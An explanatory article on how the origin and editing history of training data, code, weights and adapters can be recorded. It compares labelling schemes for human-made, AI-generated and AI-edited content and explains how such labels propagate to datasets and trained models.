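# Recording the origin and editing history of components in machine learning models

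## What a provenance record is and which parts of a model it can describe

A provenance record is a stored statement of where something came from and what happened to it, made by someone who took part or watched. Museums keep these records for paintings, and laboratories keep them for data. The most widely used general format comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web standards body. Its *PROV-DM* (2013) defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities that produced, influenced or delivered an object. The name of whoever wrote a training example is therefore provenance, but the example's word count is not. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives a similar example, the size of an image, which is information about the image but not part of its provenance.

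A large language model produces text by running its input through billions of weights, which are numbers set during training. People and AI systems now both produce the many separate things that go into making a model. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), businesses that host a model themselves often want to know where its data came from and under what licence.

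"Component" here means any separable part that goes into a model, including parts no longer visible in the finished file. Some usage is narrower. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) count only the trained weights and the architecture (the specification of how the weights act on an input) as the model itself, though they place training data within the model's scope because it shapes the weights.

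### The components, in the order in which they enter

A model's components usually appear in this order: collected text, synthetic text, annotations and preference judgements, training code, a written specification, weights and, sometimes, an adapter. Real projects do not follow it strictly. Code, for example, exists from the first day.

Collected text is mostly web pages, and it used to be safe to assume that people had written them. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from crawls between 2019 and 2026 and estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, against almost none before 2022. The share ranged from 11.6% on the most heavily linked domains to 27.5% on the least linked. A developer who downloads web text therefore gets a mixture of human and AI text, usually with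 no statement of who or what wrote each page.

Synthetic text is text that a developer has a model write for use in training, usually from existing material. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents FinePhrase, a set of 486 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model produced by rephrasing web pages. SYNTH, the corpus in *It's All Training* (2026), is wholly synthetic, but its makers generated it from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. In both cases, a provenance record can include the source material, which the label "synthetic" omits.

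An annotation is a note attached to an example, such as "toxic" or "correct", and a preference judgement picks the better of two answers. Paid raters used to supply most of both, but developers now give much of this work to models. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, the model critiques and revises its own responses against written principles, so training does not rely solely on human feedback (Fortune, 2026). Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, that an annotating model may introduce problems from its own undisclosed training data.

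Training code can come from a programmer, a coding model or both in turns. It has the best-kept history of any component, because programmers already store it in version control systems such as Git, which log each change and the account that made it. The account name does not show whether the person typed the change or pasted it from a model.

A written specification describes how the finished model should behave. The best-known example is Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which Anthropic uses at various stages of training. *Claude's Constitution* credits Amanda Askell with most of the text and Joe Carlsmith with significant parts, and says that several Claude models gave feedback and in many cases supplied first-draft text. This acknowledgement is a small provenance record, but it covers the document as a whole, so a reader cannot tell which sentences began as a model's draft.

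Weights are learned in training rather than written by hand. The first long training run, on bulk text, produces a base model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher shapes the student's weights even if none are copied from it. Hohensinner and colleagues note that distillation can pass on the teacher's biases and any proprietary data it took in by accident, and can add a second layer of uncertainty about sources.

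An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a base model and can be shared as a separate file. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *Zhyper* (2025) explains that the base weights stay frozen and training changes only some small added matrices. Where the base model multiplies its input by a matrix W, the adapted model multiplies it by W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they hold 65,536.

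Until recently every adapter came from a training run. In Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, a second network reads a document and outputs the adapter's numbers directly, in under a second. They trained this second network by a form of distillation in which one model plays both parts: the teacher sees the document c, the student does not, and training minimises

KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p′(y | x) ),

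where x is a question, y an answer, p the teacher's probabilities, p′ the student's, and KL a measure of how far apart the two lie. On a standard reading test the adapted model, without the document in view, reached 82.5% of the score that the base model reached with it. *Internalizer* (2026) extends the approach to a base model of 284 billion weights. An adapter can therefore be AI-made in quite a literal sense.

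### A small example, written in PROV

Suppose a developer called Ben fine-tunes a base model into a chat model on 1,000 examples, each a question with a good answer. People wrote 600 of them, a language model generated 300, and the last 100 are AI-edited, meaning that a person wrote each one and a language model then changed it.

W3C's format, PROV, describes such a history with three types of thing. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a set of weights. An activity, such as editing or training, takes place over time and uses entities or generates new ones. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and PROV defines types of agent for people, organisations and running software, which it calls a "software agent". A derivation links a new entity to an older one it came from. A revision is a derivation in which the new entity keeps substantial content from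 the old.

In PROV's text notation, with one line standing for each group of similar ones and routine declarations left out, the example looks like this:

```
agent(ex:ana, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(ex:llm, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])

wasAttributedTo(ex:e1, ex:ana)         // e1 to e600
wasAttributedTo(ex:e601, ex:llm)       // e601 to e900

wasAttributedTo(ex:draft901, ex:ana)   // drafts of e901 to e1000
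used(ex:edit901, ex:draft901, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:edit901, ex:llm, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:e901, ex:edit901, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:e901, ex:draft901, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])

hadMember(ex:set, ex:e1)               // and so on to e1000
used(ex:tune, ex:base, -)
used(ex:tune, ex:set, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:tune, ex:ben, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:chat, ex:tune, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:chat, ex:base)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:chat, ex:set)
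```

A dash means the writer left out an optional detail, such as a time. These lines can be drawn as a diagram called a lineage graph, with arrows running from the newer thing to the older.

A reader has to infer the labels "human-made" and "AI-edited" from the types of the agents in this graph, which show that a person made the draft and software then edited it. Short origin labels, which the next section covers, summarize graphs like this one. But PROV makes an agent's type optional, so a valid record can omit the information an origin label needs.

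A process can also use something without its output being derived from it. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting is not derived from that paint. Similarly, if Ben's code silently skips a dozen examples because they are too long, the run has used the set, but the chat model is not derived from those twelve examples. PROV gives no test for derivation and leaves the judgement to whoever writes the record. It also doesn't require records to be complete. In another W3C example, a newspaper publishes a record that omits its editorial process, so a missing step is only weak evidence that the step never took place.

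PROV also lets people record where a provenance record came from. It treats a named group of statements, called a bundle, as an entity with its own author and date. If Ana writes the bundle about the drafts and Ben writes the one about the training run, a reader can trust one bundle and doubt the other.

Few training teams write PROV by hand. They use experiment trackers such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, which log dataset versions, model versions and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run). *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) notes that these tools are not built for less standard facts such as preprocessing steps, and uses a Python library that outputs PROV. According to *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025), most machine learning frameworks still write provenance in their own formats, which makes records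 hard to combine across tools. Ben's tracker would probably hold the version number of his 1,000 examples, but it would hold the 600, 300 and 100 only if he typed them in.

PROV treats two entities as the same if they have the same name, even if somebody has overwritten the file that a name like "chat" refers to. Adding a hash of the file to the record solves this problem. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. The same contents always give the same hash, changing one character gives a different one, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A record that includes the hash of a model's weights therefore applies only to those exact weights.

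A digital signature links a file to a person or organisation. The signer computes the signature from the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. This check does not establish that the statements in the file are true.

### Record, inference, watermark and attribution

People use "provenance" to mean at least four different things. Ben's example number 734, which a language model wrote, is enough to show how they differ.

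The provenance record is the line that Ben's script stored when the model produced the text. It can include information that the text does not show, such as which model wrote it and from what prompt, but that information can be wrong or deliberately false.

Inference happens afterwards, when someone has the text but has no record or doesn't trust the one they have. They estimate the text's origin by looking for traits of machine writing. Visokay and colleagues used inference on a large scale to produce their web figures. They ran two detectors over their pages and corrected for each detector's misses and false alarms, using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. The correction matters a good deal because one detector's raw flags put the AI share in those early years well above the corrected estimate, and the other detector caught only about 15% of the AI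 texts in a non-English test. Such work can give a sound estimate of the AI share in a population of pages, but only a probability for a single page such as number 734.

A watermark is a signal that a system adds to content while generating it, for instance by favouring certain words in a pattern that a key holder can test for. Because the watermark is part of the text, it survives a plain copy and paste, whereas a separate record would be lost. It typically identifies only the generator that produced the passage, not later edits or the prompt.

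Training-data attribution aims to identify which of the 1,000 examples moved the chat model toward a particular answer. This is separate from recording who wrote each example, and even flawless results for one would not provide the other. Hohensinner and colleagues call the link from outputs back to source data traceability, and they report that language models cannot currently trace an output to its original sources.

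### Why weights need a different kind of record

A set of weights has no parts comparable to the sentences or lines that someone writes in text or code. An editor can mark a sentence that a model changed, and Git can show who last changed a line of code.

Suppose Ben's code takes the examples in batches of 50, so that one pass through the set takes 20 steps. At each step, the code computes the small change to every weight that would improve the model's answers on those 50 examples, averaged over the batch, and applies it. A batch contains, on average, 30 human-written examples, 15 AI-generated ones and 5 AI-edited ones, and all of them contribute to the change in each weight. Each step also starts from the weights left by the previous one, so its changes depend on every earlier batch. After 20 steps, no weight can be attributed to Ana or to the language model. Comparing the files from before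 and after training shows how much each weight changed, but not whose examples caused the change.

A provenance record can describe the fine-tuning operation. In a related distinction, Sun and colleagues classify fine-tuning as a process rather than a component, while an adapter produced by fine-tuning counts as part of the model. A useful record for Ben's chat model would include the activity (fine-tuning), the hashes of the base weights and the example set, the code version and settings, who ran it, and the hash of the resulting weights. If Ben had trained an adapter instead, the base file would have stayed the same and the adapter file would hold the whole change. The change would then be easy to isolate or remove, but the 1,000 examples would be mixed together in the adapter as thoroughly as they are in the chat model's weights.

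The operation listed in a provenance record matters even when two files look alike. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters that a network had generated from documents with adapters from ordinary fine-tuning. The generated adapters concentrated their effect in a few directions and resembled one another from document to document, while the fine-tuned ones were diffuse and nearly unrelated to one another. Merging methods that worked on the network's intermediate output, before it became weights, beat methods that combined the finished adapters. Someone who wants to combine two adapters would therefore benefit from knowing how each was made, and a label of "AI-made" or "human-made" would not be specific enough.

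## The categories human-made, AI-generated and AI-edited

An origin label summarizes a provenance record in a word or two. Ben's training set has 600 human-made, 300 AI-generated and 100 AI-edited examples, so it needs three labels. People also often edit a model's draft, and the result is human-edited AI output.

Software companies, news organisations, a web forum and the European Union have drawn up labels for origin and editing history, mostly without training data in mind. A developer who uses one of these sets of labels also adopts its boundaries between categories.

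### Labels for lines of code

*Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the company behind the Cursor code editor, has four labels for a stretch of code. The label `human` is for code that a developer wrote directly, and `ai` is for code that an AI system generated. The label `mixed` is for "human-edited AI output or AI-edited human code", and `unknown` is for code whose origin nobody can determine.

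Each record has a version number, an identifier, a time and a list of files. Under each file come the conversations that contributed to it, and under each conversation come the line ranges it produced, usually with a label and the name of the model. If Ben's training script has 70 lines, the entry for it might be:

```
{ "path": "train.py",
  "conversations": [
    { "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "provider/model" },
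      "ranges": [ { "start_line": 41, "end_line": 60 } ] },
    { "contributor": { "type": "mixed" },
      "ranges": [ { "start_line": 61, "end_line": 70 } ] } ] }
```

Lines 1 to 40 are missing from the trace. Ben may have typed them, or they may have come from a tool that keeps no traces, and the format has no rule for telling which. He could list them as `human`, but a tool that logs AI conversations is unlikely to do that for him. The label is also optional, because the format requires only line ranges for each conversation.

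To look up line 50, a reader uses the version control system to find the revision that last changed it, opens the trace for that revision and finds the range containing the line. If Ben has since re-indented line 50 by hand, the search leads to his revision, which may have no trace. A range can also include a hash of its contents so that tools can follow code that moves. The hash in Cursor's examples is a short, fast checksum, which is adequate for finding moved code but doesn't protect against forgery.

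The format is still at an early stage. Cursor lets others decide where to store traces and how to treat merged revisions, and its sample records use the version number 0.1.0, which doesn't match the pattern its schema requires.

### Labels for media and data

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, keeps a list of terms for how a piece of media came about. It began as a way to describe how someone had scanned a picture into a computer. These are the entries in IPTC's *Digital Source Type* that matter most here:

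| Value | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | media that a trained AI model created |
| `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | media that someone corrected, enhanced or extended with generative AI |
| `compositeSynthetic` | a mix of elements, at least one of them from generative AI |
| `digitalCreation` | media that a person created with non-generative tools |
| `humanEdits` | corrections or enhancements that people made with non-generative tools |
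| `algorithmicallyEnhanced` | changes by an algorithm that leave the main content alone, such as sharpening |
| `algorithmicMedia` | the output of an algorithm that uses no training data, such as a picture drawn from a formula |

The list has no value for "unknown". It used to have one for "minor" human edits, but IPTC retired it in September 2024 in favour of `humanEdits`, which covers human edits of any size.

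The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, uses these values in its manifests. A manifest is a signed file that lists statements about a piece of content and applies only to that exact content. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains that the value normally belongs to an action rather than to the whole file. A new AI picture gets the action `created` with the value `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. If a person later retouches it, the next manifest begins with `opened`, which refers to the earlier version, and continues with `edited` and the value `humanEdits`. Readers can distinguish AI content edited by a person from human content edited by AI as long as they follow the chain of manifests back.

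The last value alone can mislead. C2PA also uses `humanEdits` for content that a person produced, although IPTC has `digitalCreation` for that. One C2PA example labels a generative edit with the IPTC value for AI editing, while another uses the value for wholly generated media. A developer who filtered out everything labelled as wholly generated could therefore lose retouched photographs along with synthetic ones.

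A C2PA action can also mark which part of a file it changed, such as a rectangle in a picture or paragraphs 3 to 5 of a document. Tools that can't tell which part changed may leave this out. A separate statement can name the model and the level of human oversight.

In June 2025, C2PA added a type for rows of training data, which are not media. C2PA's *Digital Source Type* (2025) covers generated data in formats such as CSV, a plain-text table. This type has the same name as IPTC's, `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, and only the web address in front of the name differs. A tool that stores the name without the address will mix up the two types.

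### A forum's rules for prose

LessWrong, a discussion forum, changed its rules on AI writing in 2026. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* defines "LLM output" (LLM stands for large language model) as text that a model wrote entirely, human text that a model substantially edited, or model text that a person edited. Authors must put all such text in a marked block that names the model. They don't need a block for code, human text with light AI edits, or human text whose facts and arguments came from research with a model.

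A person's draft can still count as human after light editing by a model, but a model's draft remains LLM output however much a person rewrites it. The moderators draw this distinction because they want posts to be testimony. A reader should be able to ask an author why they are so confident of a claim without hearing that a model wrote the sentence and the author doesn't believe it. Someone who edits a model's draft can easily leave in sentences they would never have written.

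Neel Nanda dictates rough drafts, has a model rework them and then edits the result. In the comments, he asked for a scale of AI involvement instead of a yes-or-no rule. A moderator answered that labelling a post "50% AI written" would hardly help, since a model might have made up some of the experiences the post reports.

The post does not define "substantially"; a footnote reads "We'll know it when we see it." In the comments, a moderator set the threshold somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. Nanda's posts were acceptable, partly because the site's detector gave them a score of zero. In practice, the category depends on how a text reads as well as how its author made it.

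### The European Union's drafts and icons

The European Union adopted a similar distinction, dropped it and then brought part of it back. Article 50 of its AI Act requires visible labels on deepfakes and on some AI text about matters of public interest from 2 August 2026, and a voluntary code sets out how to apply them. In the code's first draft, of December 2025, the European Commission (2025) divided this content into two categories. "Fully AI-generated" content was what the system produced autonomously, with no authentic human-authored material. "AI-assisted" content mixed human and AI work, with the AI's part affecting qualities such as meaning, factual accuracy or emotional tone. Examples included a model's summary of a human text, and noise removal that makes an interview seem to have taken place elsewhere.

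The second draft, of March 2026, dropped both categories. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) cites the general aims of a simpler code, more flexibility and a lighter compliance burden, but the Commission gave no separate reason for this cut. *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, a commentary from the following week, suggests less charitably that the Commission tried and failed to define the boundary, then deleted the definition. It points out that a photographer who removes a power line from a landscape and a propagandist who fabricates a picture of a politician are both using generative AI. The boundary is indeed difficult to define, but the commentary has no evidence about what the drafters were thinking.

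In June 2026, the European Commission offered an optional icon in three variants alongside the final code. The basic icon is for any AI involvement. The "fully AI-generated" icon, according to PayTechLaw, is for content with no human-created elements or human editorial control apart from prompting. The "partially AI-modified" icon is for existing human-made content partly changed with AI. The law firm Philip Lee gives the example of a photograph of an empty apartment that AI has furnished. Human-edited AI output has no icon of its own. According to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*, people in user tests recognised the basic icon better with a word such as "modified" beside it.

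A publisher who can't decide between the two specific icons can use the basic one. The distinction returned as an option, which is at least as consistent with the Commission's stated aim of a lighter burden as with the theory that the definition failed.

The AI Act also requires companies that provide generative AI to put a machine-readable mark on its output. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) counts content that mixes AI and human material as synthetic for this purpose, but excludes source code and messages that only machines read. The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists other exceptions, including AI translations and standard editing that doesn't change the meaning. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, says standard editing includes correcting spelling and grammar.

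### Several labels in place of one

Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, gives a text several separate ratings, which he calls facets. Three of them form the core:

- Form runs from F0, no changes to an existing text, through F1, corrected spelling, to F4, a restructured argument.
- Generation runs from G0, fully human-authored, through G2, a simple prompt, and G4, a long conversation with a model, to G5, a structured pipeline.
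- Evaluation runs from E0, no review, through E3, full human review, to E4, independent or multi-stage checks.

Three optional facets cover why the author used AI (Intent), who directed the work (Control) and whether anyone could reconstruct the process (Traceability). A paragraph rated F0, G2, E3 came from a simple prompt, and a person then reviewed all of it without changing it. Labeling that paragraph "AI-generated" would be correct but would leave out the review.

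The Form rating doesn't show who made the changes. An essay corrected by a human proofreader and one corrected by a model could both be rated F1, G0, E3, and only the optional Intent or Control rating would distinguish them.

The core facets allow 150 combinations and the full set 18,750, which is a lot to ask of an annotator. Xexéo warns of annotator fatigue, inconsistency and false precision, and he has not yet tested whether different people would give the same text the same ratings. He rates the traceability of his own article as T2 (prompts or excerpts available) in one place and T3 (full logs and intermediate versions available) in another, even though he presumably knows its history better than any outside annotator could.

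### Six hard cases

The sets of categories differ most on borderline cases. Some of these entries apply a set to material it wasn't designed for, since Agent Trace is for code and the EU's visible labels are only for deepfakes and certain published text.

| Case | Agent Trace | IPTC and C2PA | LessWrong | EU | Facets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human essay that a model spell-checked | `mixed` for corrected lines, `human` for the rest | AI-edited, or algorithmically enhanced | Not LLM output | No mark (standard editing) | F1, G0, I1 (linguistic correction) |
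| Model draft that a person half rewrote | `mixed` | AI-generated, then human edits | LLM output | Synthetic; only the basic icon fits | F3 or F4, G2 to G4 |
| Machine translation of a human text | `ai` or `mixed` | AI-edited | Probably LLM output | No mark (translation) | G2, I2 (transformation of existing text) |
| Best of ten model answers, chosen by a person | `ai` | AI-generated | LLM output | Synthetic; probably the "fully AI-generated" icon | F0, G2, C3 (human selection) |
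| Human question with a model answer that a person checked | `human` question, `ai` answer | Composite with an AI element | Only the answer goes in a block | Synthetic; a real editorial review can remove the need for a visible label | Question G0; answer G2, E3 |
| 10,000 rows from a script that an agent wrote | `ai` | Generated data if the script calls a model; otherwise closest to purely algorithmic | Script exempt as code; rows not covered | Script exempt; rows too if only machines read them | G5, C4 (largely autonomous) |

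The sets of categories differ most clearly on translation. C2PA reserves its "wholly generated" value for work that does not use existing media as a main input, so a translation counts as an edit. LessWrong's rules don't mention translation, but a model that translates a text rewrites every sentence. The EU rules don't require a mark on the output, so a developer who relied on those marks to find machine-written text would miss every exempt translation.

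When a person picks the best of ten AI answers, the single-label sets more or less agree that the text is AI-generated, and none of them records the person's choice. Choosing one answer out of ten adds at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of information, far less than it takes to write a paragraph. But someone who makes 10,000 such choices and always prefers short, blunt answers will end up with a data set of short, blunt answers. Xexéo's Control facet is the only part of the table that records the selection.

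The 10,000 rows are AI-generated in the ordinary sense if the script sends each row's prompt to a model. If the script only puts random numbers into "What is a + b?", no model takes part once the script exists. Cursor's guidance is to credit an agent with the code its script produces, for example by comparing the files before and after the script runs. Applied to rows, this guidance would put the rows from both scripts under `ai`, while IPTC's definitions would separate them. It is safest to record that an agent wrote the script and the script produced the rows.

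### The choices beneath the labels

The label can depend on the first author or the last editor. An Agent Trace label can reflect both, but the lookup starts from whoever last changed the line. C2PA records each step, and the reader has to trace the history. LessWrong's rule doesn't consistently follow either the first author or the last editor. Text permanently counts as LLM output once a model has written the draft or changed much of it. That is sensible for a forum that wants to know whether people mean what they post. Applied to training data, the rule discards information, because it puts a model's raw output in the same category as a version that an expert spent an hour correcting.

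The label `mixed` also discards the order of events. If Ben labelled his 100 AI-edited examples `mixed`, a reader couldn't tell whether people had written them and a model had edited them, or the other way round. Two labels, one for each order, would solve this, and a tool that logs each edit as it happens already records the information needed to choose between them.

Most of the sets of categories classify a text by who wrote the words, not who came up with the ideas. If a model suggests an argument and a person writes it up, LessWrong counts the text as human, unless the person has copied whole phrases. If a person works out an argument in a detailed prompt and a model writes it up, the text is AI-generated, and the EU's "fully AI-generated" icon explicitly applies regardless of prompting. One LessWrong commenter objected that knowing whether a model had supplied the facts mattered more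 than knowing whether it had supplied the wording. Xexéo has an Intent level for conceptual help, I4, which can apply even if a person has rewritten every sentence. An outsider can compare two versions of a text, but usually only the author can report where an idea came from.

The sets also differ on how much editing it takes to change a label. Agent Trace has no minimum, so correcting one comma changes a line from `human` to `mixed`. LessWrong's rule depends roughly on how much text is edited. The EU's exception for standard editing depends on whether the meaning changes, so it excludes adding "not" to a sentence, a one-word edit that a rule based on quantity would miss. In Ben's set, the AI share is 30% if his 100 AI-edited examples count as human and 40% if they count as AI.

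A threshold based on quantity also fails when a text is edited repeatedly. Suppose a rule ignores any edit that changes less than 5% of the words. If a model makes ten passes and changes a random 4% each time, about 0.96¹⁰, or 66%, of the original words survive. About a third of the text is then the model's, although every pass stayed below 5%. The rule works only if someone compares the latest version with the first, which means keeping the first version or at least a running total of the changes. Recording a degree, such as "34% of words changed by a model", avoids the sharp cut-off but needs the same comparison and still misses the added "not".

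Finally, a set of categories can separate "unknown" from "human" or combine them. Agent Trace has an `unknown` label, but a line with no trace has no label. In C2PA, software that checks a manifest reports unknown provenance when an ingredient (an item that went into the content) has no manifest of its own, but this is a status message, not a source type. Xexéo's I0 merges the two cases, covering both "no AI intent" and "unspecified use". On LessWrong, unmarked text is supposed to be human-written. When a user asked how to quote someone else's text that looked machine-written, the answer was to put it in a block with a label like "suspected LLM usage".

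Labelling web text of unknown origin as human-made would cause many errors. At the 24% share that Visokay and colleagues estimated, a developer who collected a million typical pages and labelled every unlabelled one human-made could get about 240,000 labels wrong. An `unknown` label takes almost no storage space, and later users can use it to find the items that still need checking.

### Authorship and reliability

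A common objection to short origin labels is that people read them as judgments of a text's quality and of who is responsible for it. Nanda wrote that he would expect to read a marked block as "high probability of slop". Xexéo points out that an AI-generated section may have been carefully reviewed, while a human-written one may contain unchecked errors. Publishers mostly agree that an AI system cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, so a person has to answer for the text whatever its label. If a label carries a stigma, people also have a reason to leave it off, which makes the records less accurate.

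Defenders of the labels reply that they were never meant as judgments. IPTC says its terms describe how someone made a piece of media, not what they intended, so it deliberately has no term for "deepfake". Cursor lists code ownership and quality among the things Agent Trace does not assess. The European Commission (2026) likewise writes in the final EU code that its labels are meant to inform people about artificial origin, not trustworthiness.

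This answer works for the definitions, but readers will still draw their own conclusions, and it fits some sets of categories better than others. LessWrong's moderators chose their categories because they care about who stands behind a text. Under the EU rules, AI text needs no visible label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) reported that, under the draft guidelines, a quick human check isn't enough. Two publishers could therefore print the same AI-written article, one with a label and one without, and a developer who collected both would be wrong to take the missing label as a sign of human authorship.

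Xexéo's separation of generation from evaluation deals with this better than a disclaimer, and it doesn't require all six facets. Ben could use three fields to record who wrote an example, who changed it afterwards and who checked it. Example 734 would then read "AI-generated, unedited, checked by Ana". The third field would also show if Ana had never looked at it.

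## How labels pass to derived data and models

So far, Ben's labels describe single examples. When he joins examples into a set, cuts one into pieces or trains a model on them, the result also needs a label. A propagation rule determines the origin label of a derived component from the labels of its sources.

### Three rules on one training set

Three possible rules give Ben's set of 600 human-made, 300 AI-generated and 100 AI-edited examples very different labels:

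- The highest-label rule ranks the labels from least to most AI-made (human-made, AI-edited, AI-generated) and gives a whole the highest label of any part. Ben's set becomes "AI-generated".
- The proportions rule keeps the shares. Ben's set becomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), in the order human-made, AI-generated, AI-edited.
- The graph rule stores the full lineage graph and computes a label only when someone needs one. If Ben wants to know how many examples a language model wrote or changed, the answer is 400. If he wants to know how many began as a person's writing, it is 700.

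The highest-label rule, which gives combined data the highest label among its parts, takes little compute, and the order of combination doesn't affect the result. It works for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a set is free of AI text, but the labels soon stop distinguishing between larger collections. Suppose 5% of text fragments are AI-made and each document joins 20 independent fragments. Only about 36% of documents (0.95²⁰) will be wholly human-made. For a collection of 20 such documents, the chance of being wholly human-made is about one in 800 million. Nearly every collection of that size therefore gets the same label, whether it contains 5% AI text or 95%.

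A page that contains one AI-made paragraph probably contains more, so real fragments are not independent. In the extreme case, where all the fragments in a document share one origin, 95% of documents would stay wholly human. This clustering delays saturation but doesn't prevent it, because people later combine the documents.

The rule also needs a rank for `unknown`. If `unknown` ranks highest, one unlabelled page makes the whole collection `unknown`. If it ranks lowest, a single page with any other label hides the unlabelled ones. Two separate flags, "contains AI text" and "contains text of unknown origin", would avoid the need to rank `unknown`, though both would end up set on nearly every large collection.

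The proportions rule does not saturate, and its shares are easy to update. If Ben adds 3,000 human-made examples, the shares become (0.9, 0.075, 0.025). He does have to choose whether to measure shares by examples or by tokens. If his AI-generated examples have 300 tokens each and the others have 100, the AI-generated share before the addition is 30% of the examples but about 56% of the tokens.

The shares don't record which examples are AI-generated. If Ben deletes his 200 shortest examples, the AI-generated share of the remaining 800 could be anything from 12.5% to 37.5%. The shares also don't record which model produced the 300 AI-generated examples. If Ben later learns that a particular model had a fault, or that its licence forbids training on its output, he can't find the affected examples or even tell whether he has any.

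Vonderhaar, Procko and Elvira (2026) point out in *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* that data cards, which summarize datasets, describe a dataset as a whole and not the origin of each item. Their method instead stores each image's history in the image file, so the history stays with the image. They collected the history for their example by hand, and they expect that storing and searching such records could be difficult for hundreds of thousands of images.

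The advantage of the graph rule is that anyone who has the graph can compute the highest label or the shares from it, while nobody can rebuild the graph from either of those.

### Expressions that separate "and" from "or"

A graph whose arrows only mean "derived from" doesn't show whether an item needed all of its sources or any one of them. Suppose a model m1 rewrites a human text h1 and produces a one-sentence answer. The same sentence appears in another human text, h2. Ben's deduplication script merges the two copies into one item with h1, m1 and h2 as its sources. If Ben stops trusting m1, he can't tell from this list whether to delete the item.

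Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, solved this problem for databases. They tag each row of a query's result with an algebraic expression, in which · means that the query used two sources together and + means that either was enough. Ben can treat the model as one more source and write his item as

h1·m1 + h2.

To stop trusting m1, he sets it to 0. The expression becomes h1·0 + h2 = h2, so the human text still supports the item and he can keep it. If he also sets h2 to 0, the result is 0 and he has to remove the item.

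The values in such an expression can come from any commutative semiring. This is a set with two operations, + and ·, both of which are associative and commutative. Adding 0 changes nothing, multiplying by 1 changes nothing, multiplying by 0 gives 0, and · distributes over +. Green and colleagues show that the usual laws for combining database tables hold exactly when the tags have these properties. Different semirings answer different questions about Ben's item:

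| Question | Values of h1, m1, h2 | Meaning of · and + | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the item survive without m1? | yes, no, yes | and, or | yes |
| In how many ways did it arise? | 1, 1, 1 | ordinary arithmetic | 2 |
| What is the least AI-made way to get it? | human-made, AI-generated, human-made | higher label, lower label | human-made |

The highest-label rule is a special case of the last row. When every source is necessary, the expression contains only ·, and the result is the highest label of any source. Gatterbauer's *Principles of scalable data management* reproduces a list of practical semirings that includes one of this form, with minimum for + and maximum for ·.

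Ben can store the expression first and choose the question later. Green and colleagues prove that evaluating the stored expression gives the same result as rerunning the whole query on the new values. In their example, two result rows have the same list of sources, r and s, but different expressions: 2r² + rs for the first and 2s² + rs for the second. The first expression means that the query can produce the row in three ways, two that use r twice and one that uses r and s. If s turns out to be unreliable, the first row stays in the result and the second doesn't. The list of sources alone could not have shown this difference. If r occurs five times in the database and s once, the first expression gives 2·25 + 5 = 55, the number of copies of the first row in the result. In slides from the same year, Green and colleagues give trust conditions and the effects of deletions as their reasons for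 wanting this kind of record.

When the labels are probabilities, + has to mean "at least one of these events" rather than ordinary addition. Suppose Ben thinks that h1 has a valid licence with probability 0.9, m1 with 0.5 and h2 with 0.6, all independently. The expression then gives 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.5)(1 − 0.6) = 0.78. Ordinary addition would give 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05, which can't be a probability.

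The method covers selecting, joining and merging rows, but not subtracting one set of rows from another. This limit matters for training data because developers often delete every training example that resembles a question in a test set. An example can therefore be in the final set partly because the test set contained nothing similar, and the 2007 expressions cannot record that reason.

### Why the exactness ends at training

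Ben's fine-tuning run used the base model and all 1,000 examples together, so the expression for his chat model would be

base · e1 · e2 · … · e1000.

If Ben sets any one example to 0, the whole product is 0. This is correct in a narrow sense, since the run would have produced slightly different weights without example 734. But the product is 0 whether he removes one example with a harmless typo or 300 faulty ones. It also doesn't show what the weights would have been without example 734. In a database, he could delete one term and keep the rest of the result, but here every example can affect every weight, so in general he would have to train again to get the exact weights.

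Researchers can try to find out which weights hold which knowledge, but Hohensinner and colleagues note that this is possible only if both the weights and the training sources are open.

The simpler rules do no better with weights. Under the highest-label rule, a single AI-generated page among billions gives a model the AI-generated label, so almost every recent language model would get it. The proportions rule measures shares of the training text, which can differ greatly from influence on the model. Suppose the base model trained on 10 trillion tokens and Ben's set has 300,000. His examples are then 0.000003% of the total, so the chat model's shares are almost identical to the base model's, even though those 1,000 examples turned it into a chat model.

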